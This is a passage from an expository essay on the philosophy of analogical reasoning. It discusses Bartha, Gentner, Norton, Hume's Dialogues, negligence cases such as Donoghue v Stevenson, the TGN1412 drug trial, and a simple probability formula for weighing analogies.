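| The perimeter fixes the sum of the sides | The surface fixes the sum of the face areas | Yes |
| The product of the sides is the area | The product of the face areas is the volume squared | Yes, because the volume is largest when its square is |
| The inequality for two numbers | The inequality for three numbers | Yes |
| A square has equal sides | A cube has equal faces | Yes |

Anyone who can fill in the whole table has proved the result about boxes and no longer needs the analogy. The analogy is more useful to someone who knows the inequality only for two numbers. She doesn't know whether it holds for three, so for her the third row belongs to the neutral analogy. She knows that some critical features are present and doesn't know of any that are absent. Her conjecture is therefore plausible by Bartha's test, and she knows to look up whether the inequality holds for three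 numbers.

A different proof would have produced a different list. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) uses calculus in a close variant of the example. If x + y equals a constant c, the area is x(c − x), and the derivative test puts the maximum at x = c/2. The list then includes a test for the maximum of a function, which has a counterpart for functions of two variables, and no longer includes the inequality of means. Whether a feature is critical therefore depends on both the conclusion and the account given of why it holds in the source.

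In mathematics this does no harm, because any valid proof will do. Outside mathematics, people may have the wrong account of the source, and a likeness that seemed accidental may turn out to be essential, or the reverse, as they learn more about it. Reid's list of likenesses between the Earth and other planets included moons, which seem accidental to the question of whether there is life. But some scientists have conjectured that life on Earth began in tide pools. If they are right, a moon large enough to raise tides may be essential, and Easwaran notes that the moons of Mars are too small. If life began in hot springs on the sea floor instead, the moons may be accidental after all.

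### Links that are not causes

Bartha's link need not run from cause to effect, so his model has room for arguments that Hesse's causal condition excludes. He distinguishes four kinds of link:

| Kind of link | How the features are related in the source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The shared features lead to the projected one | Beta-blockers in animals and humans |
| Explanatory | The projected feature would explain the shared ones | Priestley's law of electrical force |
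| Functional | The projected feature is the purpose of the shared ones | Potters' marks in Peru |
| Correlative | The features go together for no known reason | Franklin's lightning rod |

Different kinds of link require the arguer to check different things. Priestley argued backwards, from the absence of force inside a charged sphere to a law that would explain it. On Bartha's account, he needed to know that the law would have that effect in the electrical case, which it would. A researcher who argues forwards, from animals to humans, does not need to know that the shared features guarantee the result in humans, because if she knew that, she would not need the animal evidence. Easwaran finds some of these separate rules illuminating and others ad hoc.

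Bartha also worried for much of his book that the test was too easy to pass, since one shared critical feature is enough if nobody knows of a critical difference. Reid's argument for life on other planets passes, for example. Most life on Earth depends on sunlight, which the other planets also receive, and in 1785 nobody could say that those planets lacked air or water. Mill dismissed the argument because of that same ignorance.

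Bartha's defence is a version of his used-car argument, in which people imagine knowing as little about the source as they now know about the target. If the researchers had known only those facts about beta-blockers in animals whose human counterparts they now know, they should not have ruled out an effect on animal hearts, because they might have gone on to discover one (as they did). They are now in the same position with respect to human hearts, so they should not rule out an effect there either.

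The defence justifies keeping an open mind, but people who cannot investigate further also need to know how many of the critical features they have confirmed. Bartha accepts that an argument becomes stronger as more critical features turn out to be shared. Both arguments pass the test, but only the researchers' argument is much use to someone who must act now, because they knew most of the mechanism on which their conclusion depended, whereas Reid had confirmed little beyond sunlight.

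### Connected systems of relations

Gentner developed structure-mapping theory to explain how people understand a comparison such as "the hydrogen atom is like the solar system". She sorted what they know about the source (here, the solar system) into three groups. Attributes belong to single objects (the sun is yellow). Relations hold between objects (the planet goes round the sun). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when the sun's pull *causes* the planet to go round it.

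According to Gentner, people who interpret an analogy drop the attributes and try to keep the relations. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones, which she calls the systematicity principle. This explains why people who compare the atom to the solar system carry over the idea that the sun is more massive than the planet, but not that it is hotter, though "more massive than" and "hotter than" have the same grammatical form. They infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electron. Mass is connected with the other relations because when two bodies pull on each other with the same force, the lighter one accelerates more. If the planet were heavier, the sun would go round it. Temperature plays no such part in keeping the planet in its orbit.

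In another of her examples, somebody explains how a house loses heat in winter by saying that heat is like water. The hearer may know that a vessel of water can have a lid, and that a puncture in the vessel causes the water to flow out. The second fact contains a higher-order relation, so the hearer carries it over and thinks of heat escaping through a gap in the wall.

Gentner's principle is of some use as a guide to essential likenesses. Features that depend on one another form connected systems, so preferring such systems will often pick out features that matter. But her rules apply only to the form in which a person represents what they know, not to its content. Suppose the hearer believed, absurdly, that *sealing* a vessel causes the water to flow out. That belief has the same form as the belief that puncturing it does, so a program that followed her rules would give both the same score.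 The score would also stay the same if a cause prevented the projected feature instead of producing it, a problem seen in comparisons between Antarctica and Mars.

The fluid theory of heat was a well-connected system, but it wrongly treated heat as conserved. The conservation of water is connected to its flow, its pressure and the amount stored in a tank, so the systematicity principle favours carrying conservation over to heat. Some good arguments, by contrast, rest on attributes. Archaeologists who compare the marks on Moche pots with modern potters' marks start from the marks looking alike, which is the kind of likeness that Gentner's first rule discards. These cases don't refute her account of how people interpret comparisons, because people can interpret a comparison as she describes and still be wrong to believe what it suggests.

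### Galileo and the mountains of the Moon

Norton thinks the search for general rules is a mistake, whether the rules concern form or causes. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that every warranted analogy rests on a particular fact that covers both the source and the target. He calls this the fact of analogy, and it differs from case to case. Scientists judge an analogy by investigating this fact, much as they would any other.

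Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon, published in 1610. Galileo watched through his telescope as the edge of the sunlight advanced across the waxing Moon. Bright points appeared in the dark ahead of the edge, grew larger and eventually joined it. He compared them to mountain peaks on Earth, which catch the morning sun while the plains are still in shadow. The fact of analogy, according to Norton, is that straight rays of sunlight produce the shadows in both places. This fact implies that the bright points are high ground.

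The same fact let Galileo work out how high they were. A ray that just grazes the Moon at the edge of the sunlight carries straight on until it hits the peak. The centre of the Moon, the grazing point and the peak then form a right-angled triangle. If R is the Moon's radius and d the distance from the grazing point to the peak, Pythagoras' theorem gives the height h:

h = √(R² + d²) − R

Galileo saw some peaks light up when they were a twentieth of the Moon's diameter or more from the edge of the sunlit area. If the diameter is about 2,000 miles, the radius R is 1,000 and the peak's distance d from that edge is 100. The peak's distance from the Moon's center is the square root of 1,010,000, or about 1,005 miles, so the peak is about 5 miles high. Galileo's own figure was four miles, which Norton says compares well with modern estimates.

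Galileo's argument for mountains on the Moon depends little on the Earth. Norton points out that Galileo could equally have described a person in a dark room turning towards a lantern, which lights the tip of the nose before the rest of it. Any uneven object lights up in this way as it turns in light from one direction. The argument for seas on the Moon had no comparable fact to support it. Hollows on Earth hold water because there is water to run into them, and Galileo had no evidence of water on the Moon.

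Even Galileo's inference that the Moon has mountains carried some risk. He suspected that a layer of dense vapour might surround the Moon and affect the light. The rays that lit the peaks had grazed the surface, so they would have passed through a great deal of this vapour. He had to assume that it did not bend the light enough to create mirages that looked like peaks. On Norton's view, we reduce such a risk by learning more about the vapour, and a more elaborate rule for weighing likenesses would not help.

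Engineers often estimate how fast a gas in a pipe loses heat from how much friction slows it down, which is easier to measure. They took measurements to find out how far they could trust this comparison, and found that it was roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and wrong for liquids.

### When nobody knows the facts

Galileo could rely on what people already knew about light and shadow. Bartha replies to Norton that in many other cases the fact of analogy is what people hope to discover, so they cannot start from it. For example, the three medians of a triangle, which run from each corner to the middle of the opposite side, always meet at one point. One might conjecture that the four medians of a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces), which run from each corner to the centre of the opposite face, also meet at one point. This seems plausible to people who know of no general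 theorem that covers both shapes. Once they have the theorem, they can apply it directly to the tetrahedron and no longer need the triangle.

The nineteenth-century physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks were in a similar position. They expected the frequencies of the light from hydrogen to stand in whole-number ratios, like the notes of a vibrating body. The analogy was their only reason for thinking atoms vibrate this way, so on Norton's account, as Bartha reads it, they had no warrant at all. Norton could accept that verdict, since the approach failed. But the conjecture about the tetrahedron, which is true, had no better warrant at the start. If his theory puts both in the same class as a wild guess, it cannot help anyone decide which guesses to pursue.

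In later work, Norton complains that many critics of his theory confused the logic of induction, which concerns relations between propositions, with the study of what people believe. If he is right, a fact might support a conclusion even if nobody knows that fact. But this may not help someone who has to choose between two untested analogies, because she can only go by the facts she knows.

The two approaches differ most clearly over very old art. San shamans in southern Africa have used certain images to symbolise religious ideas and hallucinations. Very similar images appear in rock art that the ancestors of the San made about 3,000 years ago, and in European cave paintings at least 20,000 years old. Archaeologists have argued by analogy that the older images meant much the same thing. Under Norton's theory, this argument needs a fact that covers all three groups, such as "humans use these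 images to symbolise hallucinations". Bartha considers that far too broad and doubts that anyone can state a narrower version that still covers the European caves.

Bartha's own method lets archaeologists make progress without such a fact, by writing down a separate link for each case. For the ancestors of the San, the link might be a tradition that each generation taught to the next. The critical features are then that the same population stayed in the region and that the images kept their meaning for 3,000 years, and archaeologists can look for evidence about both. No such tradition connects the San with the painters of the European caves, so the link there would have to be something that people share without teaching it to one another, perhaps a tendency to see similar shapes in a trance. If so, the European case depends on evidence about how the brain produces hallucinations, and the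 continuity of San culture is irrelevant to it.

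## How much does a difference weaken the argument?

The San and the painters of the European caves shared no tradition, which defeats an argument based on common tradition but not one based on how human brains work. How much a difference weakens an argument therefore depends on how it affects the projected feature.

Suppose a gardener's tomatoes ripened well at her old house, and she expects them to ripen at her new one too. The two gardens differ in several ways:

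| Difference in the new garden | What it does to the tomatoes | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The fence is green, not brown | Nothing | None |
| It gets an hour less sun a day | Slows ripening a little | Some weakening |
| The last owner soaked the soil in weedkiller | Kills the plants | Defeat |
| It has none of the blight that troubled the old garden | Removes a threat | Strengthening |

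The weedkiller is a critical difference in Bartha's model, because the old crop depended on clean soil and the new garden has none. The plants would die however similar the two gardens were in other ways. A long list of differences in things like the fence, the gate and the street name would give the gardener no reason to doubt her prediction. A critical difference removes the analogy's support for the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true for another reason. She might get ripe tomatoes by planting them in pots of bought compost, but the old garden's soil would no longer be a reason to expect them.

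The number of differences matters when many of them are relevant and each weakens the argument a little. Suppose the old garden gave a good crop in nine summers out of ten, and the new one has six small drawbacks, each of which cuts the chance of a good crop by a tenth. If the drawbacks act separately, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.48, even though none of them would have worried her much alone. She has to avoid counting one drawback twice, as she might if she listed both "less sun" and "cooler soil".

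Differences that are irrelevant individually can still weaken an analogy if together they suggest that the two cases differ in kind. Suppose a forager finds a mushroom that looks like one she often eats, except that it smells different, has a ring round its stem and drops white spores instead of brown ones. None of these features makes a mushroom poisonous, and any one of them alone might only mean an odd specimen. Together, though, they are good evidence that she has found another species, so she can't assume that its chemistry is the same.

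### Colder is more alike, warmer is more promising

In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay compared Mars with Antarctica, where microbes live in frozen lakes. By analogy, simple organisms may be able to live on Mars, or may once have lived there. Mars is now very cold, like Antarctica, but it was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. That makes ancient Mars less similar to Antarctica, so anyone judging by overall similarity would think life more likely on Mars now than then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gentner's systematicity principle leads to the same conclusion.

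The answer is wrong because freezing makes life harder. The microbes live in Antarctica in spite of the cold, so the warmth of ancient Mars supports the conclusion even though it is a difference, while the cold of present-day Mars counts against it despite being a similarity. The effect of any feature of the source on the argument depends on whether the projected feature is there because of it or in spite of it.

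Warmth alone would still leave the comparison with Antarctica incomplete. The frozen lakes show that organisms can survive in such a place, but life did not have to begin there, since microbes could reach the lakes from elsewhere on Earth. Life on Mars would have had to begin on the planet or arrive from another one.

### An experiment on removing an obstacle

In 2008 the psychologists Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak published an experiment on whether people take this into account. Participants read about pairs of animals. The first animal in each pair had three features. Each of the first two "tends to cause" a fourth feature, and the third "tends to prevent" it. The animal had the fourth feature anyway. The second animal shared all three features, only the two causes, or only one cause and the preventer. Participants rated how similar the two animals were and how likely the second was to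 have the fourth feature.

If people simply went by likeness, they would think the further feature most likely in the animal that shared everything. In fact, as Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010), in *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*, report, participants thought it more likely when the preventer was missing, even though they rated that animal as less similar to the first. Colhoun and Gentner (2009), in *Inference processes in causal analogies*, repeated the experiment with 70 students, about half of whom rated similarity while the rest rated likelihood. Their average ratings were:

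| What the second animal shares with the first | Similarity (scale up to 10) | Likelihood of the further feature (scale up to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes and the preventer | 7.53 | 74.4 |
| Both causes | 6.35 | 89.4 |
| One cause and the preventer | 5.01 | 46.1 |

The animals in the last two rows each lack one feature that the first animal has. Removing the preventer raised the likelihood rating by 15 points, and removing a cause lowered it by 28.

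A calculation with invented figures shows why this is sensible. Suppose each cause produces the further feature 70% of the time when it acts alone, and the preventer blocks it 20% of the time. With both causes and no preventer, the feature fails to appear only if both causes fail, so its probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91. Adding the preventer multiplies this by 0.8, giving about 0.73. With one cause and the preventer, the probability is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. The students' ratings fall in the same order. Holyoak and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this model, in which the strengths of the causes are uncertain, because a reasoner who has seen only one example cannot know them exactly.

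Colhoun and Gentner did not accept that the result counts against theories based on likeness. They gave 22 other students a list of possible conclusions about the second animal, including whether each of the causal links held in it, and asked which were probably true. On average, the students accepted 81% of the conclusions when the animals shared all three features, 54% when they shared only the causes and 41% when they shared one cause and the preventer. The similarity ratings followed the same order. Overall likeness may therefore be a fair guide to how many conclusions can be carried over from one case to another. But someone who asks whether ancient Mars had life is asking about a single conclusion, and the students again accepted the conclusion that the animal had the further feature more often for the less similar animal (86% against 65%).

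A missing obstacle can also weaken an argument if the obstacle was a clue to which source applies. Lee and Holyoak (2010), in *Causal Models Interact with Structure Mapping to Guide Analogical Inference*, had 45 students read about two types of an imaginary liver disease in rats. In both types, a hormone and an enzyme tended to cause the disease. An antibody tended to block the enzyme in type A and the hormone in type B. The students then judged which type various human patients had.

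Some patients' reports named "hormone A" and "enzyme A", so the students could easily tell that they should compare these patients with the rats that had type A. For these patients, the absence of the antibody should make the disease more likely. Other reports mentioned only "a hormone" and "an enzyme", so the antibody's behaviour was the only clue to the type. Without that clue, the students could not tell which rats to use as the source, so they should have become less confident that the patient had that type. The results closely matched both predictions.

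How much a difference weakens the argument also depends on whether people are reasoning forwards to an effect or backwards to a cause. Sprinklers in a warehouse make a serious fire less likely. But if the warehouse has already burned down with its sprinklers working, investigators have more reason to suspect a second cause besides the faulty wiring they know about. Holyoak and colleagues' model likewise predicts that once an effect has occurred, a known obstacle raises the probability that a further suspected cause helped to produce it.

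### Hume on houses and universes

Much of David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) is a dispute about which differences matter. One speaker, Cleanthes, argues that the world is like a great machine made of smaller machines, all fitted together precisely. Machines come from intelligent minds, so the world probably does too. Another speaker, Philo, replies that we can be sure a house had a builder because we know from experience that houses come from builders. But the universe is so unlike a house, he says, that the same inference about it is at most a guess.

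Philo mentions several differences. People have known of many houses and their builders, but there is only one universe and nobody saw it begin. Houses and machines are also tiny parts of the universe, and what is true of a part may not be true of the whole. He says we can't learn how a man comes into being by watching a hair grow. Thought is only one of many causes in nature, along with heat, cold, attraction and repulsion, and he sees no reason to single it out as the origin of everything else.

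Some of these differences weaken the argument more than others. The size of the universe matters little, since a cathedral is far larger than a hut and both have builders. The lack of experience is much more serious. Cleanthes has good evidence that design explains well-fitted parts in things people make, but he needs the same link to hold for things people don't make, and he has observed no cases of design among them.

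Barker (1989), in *Reasoning by Analogy in Hume's Dialogues*, observes that general rules do little to settle the dispute between Philo and Cleanthes. Cleanthes can accept Philo's rule that "a great disproportion" between two things rules out any comparison, but deny that the disproportion is great in this case. Philo argues more effectively when he compares Cleanthes' argument with other arguments from analogy whose strength both men can judge. We can be confident that an unsupported stone will fall, because people have seen so many stones fall. If we know that blood circulates in frogs and fish, we have a good reason to think that it circulates in humans. The argument that sap must circulate in plants because blood circulates in animals is much weaker.

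Philo then offers rival analogies. The world is somewhat like an animal, so perhaps it was born, and somewhat like a vegetable, so perhaps it grew from a seed. Philo believes neither conclusion, but if Cleanthes thinks his own argument is good, he ought to think these are about as good. Since the three arguments point to different origins, none of them can be strong.

The rival analogies weaken Cleanthes's argument more than another list of differences would, because they weaken the link he relies on between well-fitted parts and design. Animals and plants have parts that fit together as well as those of any watch, and we see them come from parents and seeds. If a world that grew would be just as likely to have well-fitted parts as a designed one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding such parts does not favour design over growth. Cleanthes would need other evidence to choose between them.

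Cleanthes's best answer is to ask which of Philo's differences stops fit from being evidence of design. He says that the steps of a stair are plainly made for legs to climb, and that human legs are also made for walking and climbing, though he allows that the second conclusion is less certain. If the fit between steps and legs is evidence that somebody designed the steps, why isn't it also evidence that somebody designed the legs? The differences Philo cites, that the universe is vast, old and the only one, have nothing to do with this.

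Barker thinks another difference does matter here. He imagines people who land on an uninhabited island and find regular ledges in a cliff, just the right size for climbing. They can safely conclude that somebody cut the ledges, because people have come across many stairs that somebody made and nothing closely resembling stairs that arose without design. People have no such experience with legs. Cleanthes might reply that the process that produces legs is itself designed, like a watch factory. That is possible, but he would then be assuming what he set out to prove.

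Everyone in Hume's day also knew that creatures with legs have offspring and that stairs don't. But nobody could say why this should matter to whether legs were designed until Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. If offspring vary, and those with better legs leave more young, legs can come to fit the ground without anyone planning it. The difference became critical only when people learned more about how living things come to be as they are. However, natural selection has no bearing on versions of the design argument that start from the laws of physics.

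### A snail, a lift and a crane

Lawyers "distinguish" an earlier case when they argue that a difference defeats the analogy with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three English and Scottish cases about people hurt by someone else's careless work.

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a manufacturer owes the consumer a duty to take reasonable care. It mattered especially that the manufacturer could foresee that carelessness might hurt somebody, and that the consumer had no chance to examine the product before using it.

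In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a man was injured when a lift collapsed because an engineering firm had repaired it negligently. A lift is very different from a bottle of ginger beer, and the firm had repaired the lift rather than manufactured it. But a passenger cannot inspect a lift's machinery before getting in, just as a customer cannot inspect the contents of a sealed, opaque bottle. The court extended the principle to repairers, so the man could recover damages from the firm.

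*Farr v Butters Brothers* (1932) concerned a workman injured by a defective crane. Like the ginger beer, the crane came from a manufacturer, so on that point it was closer to *Donoghue* than the lift case was. But the workman had been able to examine the crane and even knew about its defects, so the court refused to apply the principle.

| Case | What caused the harm | Could the injured person inspect it? | Did the duty apply? |
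|---|---|---|---|
| *Donoghue* | Ginger beer from a manufacturer | No | Yes |
| *Haseldine* | A lift repaired by engineers | No | Yes |
| *Farr* | A crane from a manufacturer | Yes | No |

The chance to inspect was decisive because the duty exists to protect people who cannot protect themselves, and somebody who can find a fault and avoid it needs that protection less. The kind of product has no such connection to the duty's purpose.

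*Farr* differs from *Donoghue* in two ways that are easy to confuse, though, since the workman both could have inspected the crane and knew that it was faulty. Suppose a later worker could have inspected a machine but had no reason to, and didn't. Her lawyer could argue that *Farr* depended on what the workman knew, while the manufacturer's lawyer would say that the chance to inspect was enough. The court would have to settle this by deciding how far the reason for the duty extends, not by counting likenesses, and that is partly a decision about what the law ought to be. Scientists who disagree about which differences between mice and people matter cannot settle the question by deciding what the answer ought to be.

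### Differences that nobody knows about

Scientists can also fail to notice a critical difference until it does harm. When researchers have looked for one and found none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely their search was to find one if it existed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a critical difference exists. Finding nothing reduces that chance to about 1% if the search would detect the difference 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would detect it 20% of the time.

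Schaumann saw that meperidine made mice curl their tails, as morphine does, and guessed correctly that it would also relieve pain in people. It became a widely used painkiller. Mice differ from people in many ways, and he could not have known whether any of these differences mattered. Scientists did not identify the receptors that both drugs act on until the 1970s.

The other drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It activates T cells, a type of white blood cell, by attaching to a receptor called CD28. Monkeys had tolerated doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without serious ill effects. In March 2006, doctors at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller. Within about 90 minutes, the men began to fall ill as their immune systems released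 large amounts of inflammatory chemicals. Several of their organs began to fail, and all six needed intensive care. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The monkeys had seemed a good source because, as far as the developers could tell, the drug attached to CD28 in monkeys just as it did in people. In 2010 researchers at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control reported a likely explanation for the failure. Certain T cells that respond quickly to infections the body has had before carry CD28 in humans but have lost it in the monkeys. The drug could therefore activate cells in the volunteers that it could not activate in the animals. The developers had checked that the receptor matched, but the result also depended on which cells carried it.

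The success of one drug and the failure of the other do not by themselves show that Schaumann reasoned well and TeGenero badly, since neither knew of a critical difference beforehand. But Schaumann had one advantage: doctors had used morphine on people for more than a century, so he knew of a drug that both curled the tails of mice and relieved human pain. The differences between mice and people had not stopped morphine from doing both. TGN1412 belonged to a new type of drug that nobody had given to a human, so its developers had no comparable example to show that results in monkeys would carry over to people.

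The small dose was meant to allow for unknown differences, and it would have done so if people had been somewhat more sensitive than monkeys. It gave much less protection against a difference in the kinds of cells that could respond at all. Later calculations suggested that even 0.1 milligrams per kilogram was enough to occupy most of the CD28 receptors in a man's body.

The doctors had also treated the six men only about ten minutes apart, too soon for the first man's reaction to serve as a warning. An official inquiry recommended that in future trials of this kind, doctors treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next. The first volunteer's reaction is then evidence about the others, who are much more like that volunteer than any monkey is.

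## How bold a conclusion can an analogy support?

TeGenero's developers could infer from the health of their monkeys that a tiny dose of their drug was worth trying in one volunteer, or that it would probably be safe for six men in quick succession. Both conclusions relied on the same comparison with monkeys, but the second needed much better support because it was bolder. Boldness is how much a conclusion claims, and it has three parts: content, precision and confidence.

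The gardener who moved house could likewise draw any of four conclusions from her old tomatoes.

| Conclusion | The gardener's version | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Tomatoes might ripen here | Nothing that rules it out |
| Worth investigating | One plant is worth a try | Some of what ripened the old crop is here, and nothing vital is known to be missing |
| Probable | Tomatoes will probably ripen here | Most of what ripened the old crop is here |
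| Probable, with a value or date | They will probably ripen in the first week of August | The same causes are here and work at the same pace |

She hardly needs an analogy for the first conclusion, since someone who had never grown a tomato could draw it too. The last is much harder to support because it gives a date, which makes small differences matter. If an hour less sun a day delays the crop by ten days, the tomatoes will still ripen, but not in the first week of August. The middle two conclusions can't quite be ranked by strength, since trying may be worth the price of a packet of seeds even if success is unlikely.

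### Reid, Darwin and Priestley

Taken alone, Reid's phrase "not unreasonable to think" would make life on other planets only a little more than possible. But he also claimed "some probability" for it, so his conclusion belongs at the bottom of the probable range. It was also vague, because he did not say which planets had living creatures, what they were like or how many there were.

That vagueness helps explain why Stebbing tolerated the argument, since a vague claim can come true in many ways. Suppose each of Reid's five planets independently had a 5% chance of life. The chance of life on Mars would be 5%, but the chance of life on at least one of the five would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Mill could still object that nobody knew enough to justify the 5%. Stebbing's tolerance covers only what Reid wrote, so it would not extend to someone who used the same similarities to argue for forests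 on Mars.

Reid was much stricter about another analogy. Some philosophers compared a person with two opposing motives to a balance with a weight in each pan. A balance cannot tip when the weights are equal, so they concluded that a person cannot choose when the motives are equal. Some medieval philosophers even held that a hungry ass between two equally attractive bundles of hay must starve. Reid replied that a lifeless balance is too unlike an active being to support any such argument. The conclusion was also very bold, since a single ass that ate in that situation would refute it.

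The geologist Adam Sedgwick accused Darwin of abandoning the proper methods of science. Darwin, in *To J. S. Henslow 8 May [1860]*, pointed out that physicists had explained light by inventing waves in a hypothetical substance, the ether. He asked why he could not invent natural selection in the same way and see how many facts it explained.

Darwin based the "very slight degree" of probability that he claimed in advance on both the analogy with domestic breeding and the knowledge that wild organisms vary and struggle to exist. Without variation and struggle, nothing in nature would correspond to the breeder who picks which animals to mate. He added in a postscript that he could understand people who said natural selection failed to explain large classes of facts. He objected only to the charge that he was wrong to try it.

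In a letter to another botanist, Joseph Hooker, Darwin made the bolder claim that selection accounts for adaptation in all but rare cases. He went further because he saw adaptation in almost every organism, which is evidence from wild nature rather than from pigeon breeding.

Priestley's conclusion was far more precise. In December 1766 he followed Franklin's instructions and found that he could take electricity from the outside of a charged metal cup but not from the inside. In a passage from his 1767 history of electricity, reproduced in Revolutionary Players' *Electricity in Warrington*, he asked, "May we not infer from this experiment" that electrical attraction follows the same law as gravity and weakens with the square of the distance?

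| | Content | Precision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid | Other planets have living creatures | Very low | Low |
| Darwin | Selection has shaped wild species | Low | Very low before he looked at what it explained |
| Priestley | Electricity obeys the law of gravity | High, since it gives an exact power | Tentative enough to put as a question |

### How Priestley could be so precise

Priestley could suggest an exact law because his analogy drew on an exact relationship in gravity. A person inside a hollow spherical shell might be one foot from the wall in front of her and three feet from the wall behind. A narrow cone extending in front of her takes in a small patch of wall. The same cone extending behind her takes in a patch three times as wide, with nine times the area. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, each square inch of the far patch pulls one-ninth as hard as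 a square inch of the near one. The two patches therefore pull equally hard in opposite directions and cancel out.

No other power of the distance has this effect. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, each square inch of the far patch would pull 1/27 as hard, and the whole patch would pull a third as hard as the near one. If gravity weakened in simple proportion to distance, the far patch would pull three times as hard. The absence of force inside a shell therefore indicates that the force weakens with the square of the distance. If Priestley had known only that gravity gets weaker with distance, the analogy could have supported only an equally vague conclusion about electricity.

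Priestley still had reason to be tentative, because Newton's theorem is about a complete spherical shell and he had used a cup. He could also have drawn the analogy from air, since people thought of electricity as an elastic fluid like it. Newton had shown that particles of air would have to repel each other with a force inversely proportional to distance, so anyone who argued from air would have arrived at a different law.

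The physicist Henry Cavendish was more cautious than Priestley (Jungnickel and McCormmach, 2016, *Electricity*). In 1771 he assumed only that the electric force weakens with some power of the distance lower than the cube, though he already suspected the square. He worked out that a charged particle inside a charged sphere would be pushed towards the centre if the power was higher than 2, and away from it if the power was lower. He also showed that electricity and air could not follow the same law.

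Cavendish later tested the inverse-square law for electricity with two metal-coated globes, one inside the other. He joined them with a wire, charged the outer globe and found no charge on the inner one, as the law predicts. In *Law of Electrical Force* (1785), Coulomb reported the same law from direct measurements of the repulsion between two small charged spheres. These experiments justified more confidence in the exact power than the analogy with gravity could.

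### A formula for illustration

A simple formula shows how boldness and likeness work together. It is only an illustration, since people rarely have reliable figures to put into it:

P = r·a + (1 − r)·b

P is the probability of the conclusion, and r is the probability that whatever produces the feature in the source also operates in the target. If it does, the target has the feature with probability a. If it doesn't, the target may still have the feature for some other reason, with probability b.

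Suppose the gardener has seen her new garden only once, in winter. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it has what ripened her tomatoes at the old house, so r is 0.3. The old garden gave a good crop in nine summers out of ten, so a is 0.9. Without it, she might still get ripe tomatoes some other way, perhaps in pots, so she sets b at 0.1. The probability of ripe tomatoes is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.34. If r were 0.6, the probability would be 0.58.

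The bolder conclusion is that the tomatoes will ripen in the first week of August. At the old house they ripened that week in fewer than half of summers, so a is now 0.45, and b is 0.01. With r at 0.3, the probability is 0.135 + 0.007, or about 0.14.

| Chance that the same causes operate (r) | Tomatoes ripen | Tomatoes ripen in the first week of August |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
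| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The bottom row gives the highest probability the analogy could support. Even if the two gardens were the same in every way that mattered, the gardener should not put the chance of ripe tomatoes in that week above 0.45, because the ripening date varied at the old house too. Someone who had grown tomatoes there for only one summer would not know how much the date varies, so she could easily be too confident about the new garden, however well it matched the old one.

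The top row is easy to forget. Suppose a neighbour agrees that r is 0.3 but thinks that tomatoes ripen in half of all gardens that lack whatever the old one had. His b is 0.5, so his answer is 0.27 + 0.35, or 0.62. He is more confident than the gardener, but less of his confidence comes from the analogy, since he would have put the chance at 0.5 without it.

An analogy can also multiply the probability of a bold conclusion by more than that of a modest one and still leave the bold one improbable. With r at 0.3, the comparison with the old garden makes ripe tomatoes about three times as likely as they would be if r were zero, and ripe tomatoes in that particular week about fourteen times as likely. Yet the dated prediction is probably false. Priestley's analogy was useful in this way because it made one exact law more plausible than many others. The physicist Norman Campbell thought analogy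 had done the same for Fourier's theory of heat, which was otherwise one of many theories that could explain the same laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a hypothesis can lose this advantage, for example if it contradicts accepted theory or if a clearly better analogy supports a rival.

### What changes r

Finding an essential likeness raises r because people are more likely to find one if the same causes operate in the target. Suppose the gardener has the new soil tested. If the garden has everything that ripened the old crop, the soil has a 98% chance of passing. If the garden lacks something, she puts the chance at 28%, since the missing thing could be sunlight. The likelihood ratio is 98 ÷ 28, or 3.5. Her starting odds for r are 3 to 7, and multiplying them by 3.5 gives 10.5 to 7, a probability of 0.6. A pass therefore raises her probability of ripe tomatoes from 0.34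 to 0.58, and of ripe tomatoes in the first week of August from 0.14 to 0.27.

An accidental likeness, such as a letterbox of the same colour, has a ratio of 1, so r stays at 0.6 even if we add twenty more like it.

Differences fit into the formula too. Weedkiller in the soil reduces r to zero, which leaves only b, the chance that she will succeed some other way. An hour less sun a day mostly lowers a, by much more for the dated prediction than for the undated one.

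### When the likenesses are old news

The soil test gave the gardener new evidence, but many arguments from analogy contain no new evidence. Reid's educated readers already knew that the planets go round the sun and get their light from it. It is hard to see why a reminder should make them more confident that there is life on the planets.

The puzzle is sharpest for Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and change them when they learn something. For them, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if H is more probable given E than it was before. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

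P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

If a person is already certain of E, then P(E) and P(E given H) are both 1, so E leaves the probability of H unchanged and gives it no support. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. A person who has never considered H may also have no earlier probability to start from.

Schaumann's argument largely avoids the problem, because he had only just seen meperidine curl the tails of mice. Experiments on a stand-in for something that cannot be tested directly also avoid it, since their results are new. One might reply in Reid's defense that his readers learned something too, namely that facts they knew were relevant to a question they had not considered. That is probably what happens when an old comparison changes someone's mind. But the standard theory cannot account for this kind of learning, because it assumes that people have already worked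 out everything that follows from what they know.

### Setting the starting probability

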